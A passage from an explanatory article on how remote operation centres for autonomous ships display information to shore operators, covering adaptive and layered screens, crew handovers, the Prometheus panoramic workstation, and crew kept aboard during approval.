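A changing display is also harder to learn, because operators find information quickly when it is always in the same place. If an emergency layout appears once in 20 watches, an operator who works 15 watches a month will see it less than once a month, and always under stress. Regular simulator practice would help, as would a fixed layout in which only the contents change, with the reason always in one corner and the deadline in another.

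Some kinds of adaptation don't require guessing the operator's mental state. Porathe proposes "operator readiness levels", which a centre would assign in advance. An operator scheduled to watch six ships on the open ocean would be allowed more time to respond than one bringing a single ship into port, and the software would plan its requests accordingly. Yang's prototype adapts to events. It brings the cabin camera to the front when a passenger is in difficulty, and the dock and side views when there is a docking problem. Operators can learn both patterns because they know what triggers them.

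### What working centres display

Companies have published little about the screens in their remote centres. The most specific recent account, Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (July 2026), describes work by Kongsberg Maritime and the research project SEAMLESS. In normal operation, the crew on shore sees only the most critical information about each ship, which lets it monitor several at once. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to a full overview. Kongsberg's Morten Ingebretsen says operators already have the same overview for Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that maps and inspects the seabed.

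This layered display changes with the event, much like Yang's. The second layer appears without the operator asking for it, but only after the system recognises the problem. Krogness does not say whether the overview includes a reason for a proposed manoeuvre, a rule number or any alternatives.

If several ships have problems at once, another crew takes over responsibility for some of them. That reduces the first operator's workload, but the second starts without knowing the traffic situation or what the first has approved. Lynch recommends a standard procedure for these handovers that includes stating which mode the automation is in. The new operator would learn more from a one-line record such as "starboard turn approved at 14:10, crossing ship not answering radio" than from a fresh explanation of the turn.

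Research centres have put much of their effort into showing operators the view from the ship. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes Prometheus, an NTNU workstation with a 225-degree panoramic display, directional sound and vibration feedback. Its designers built seven rounds of prototypes and tested it with the small ferry milliAmpere1. They report better awareness and lower mental load, though the article gives no figures. Prometheus does not explain the software's decisions, but its wide view gives an operator a better chance of spotting a boat that the software has missed.

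For now, some ships also keep people on board as a safeguard. The electric cargo vessel *Marit* is designed to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but in July 2026 it still carried two people while it awaited final approval. They can take control if necessary and check an explanation by looking out of the window.
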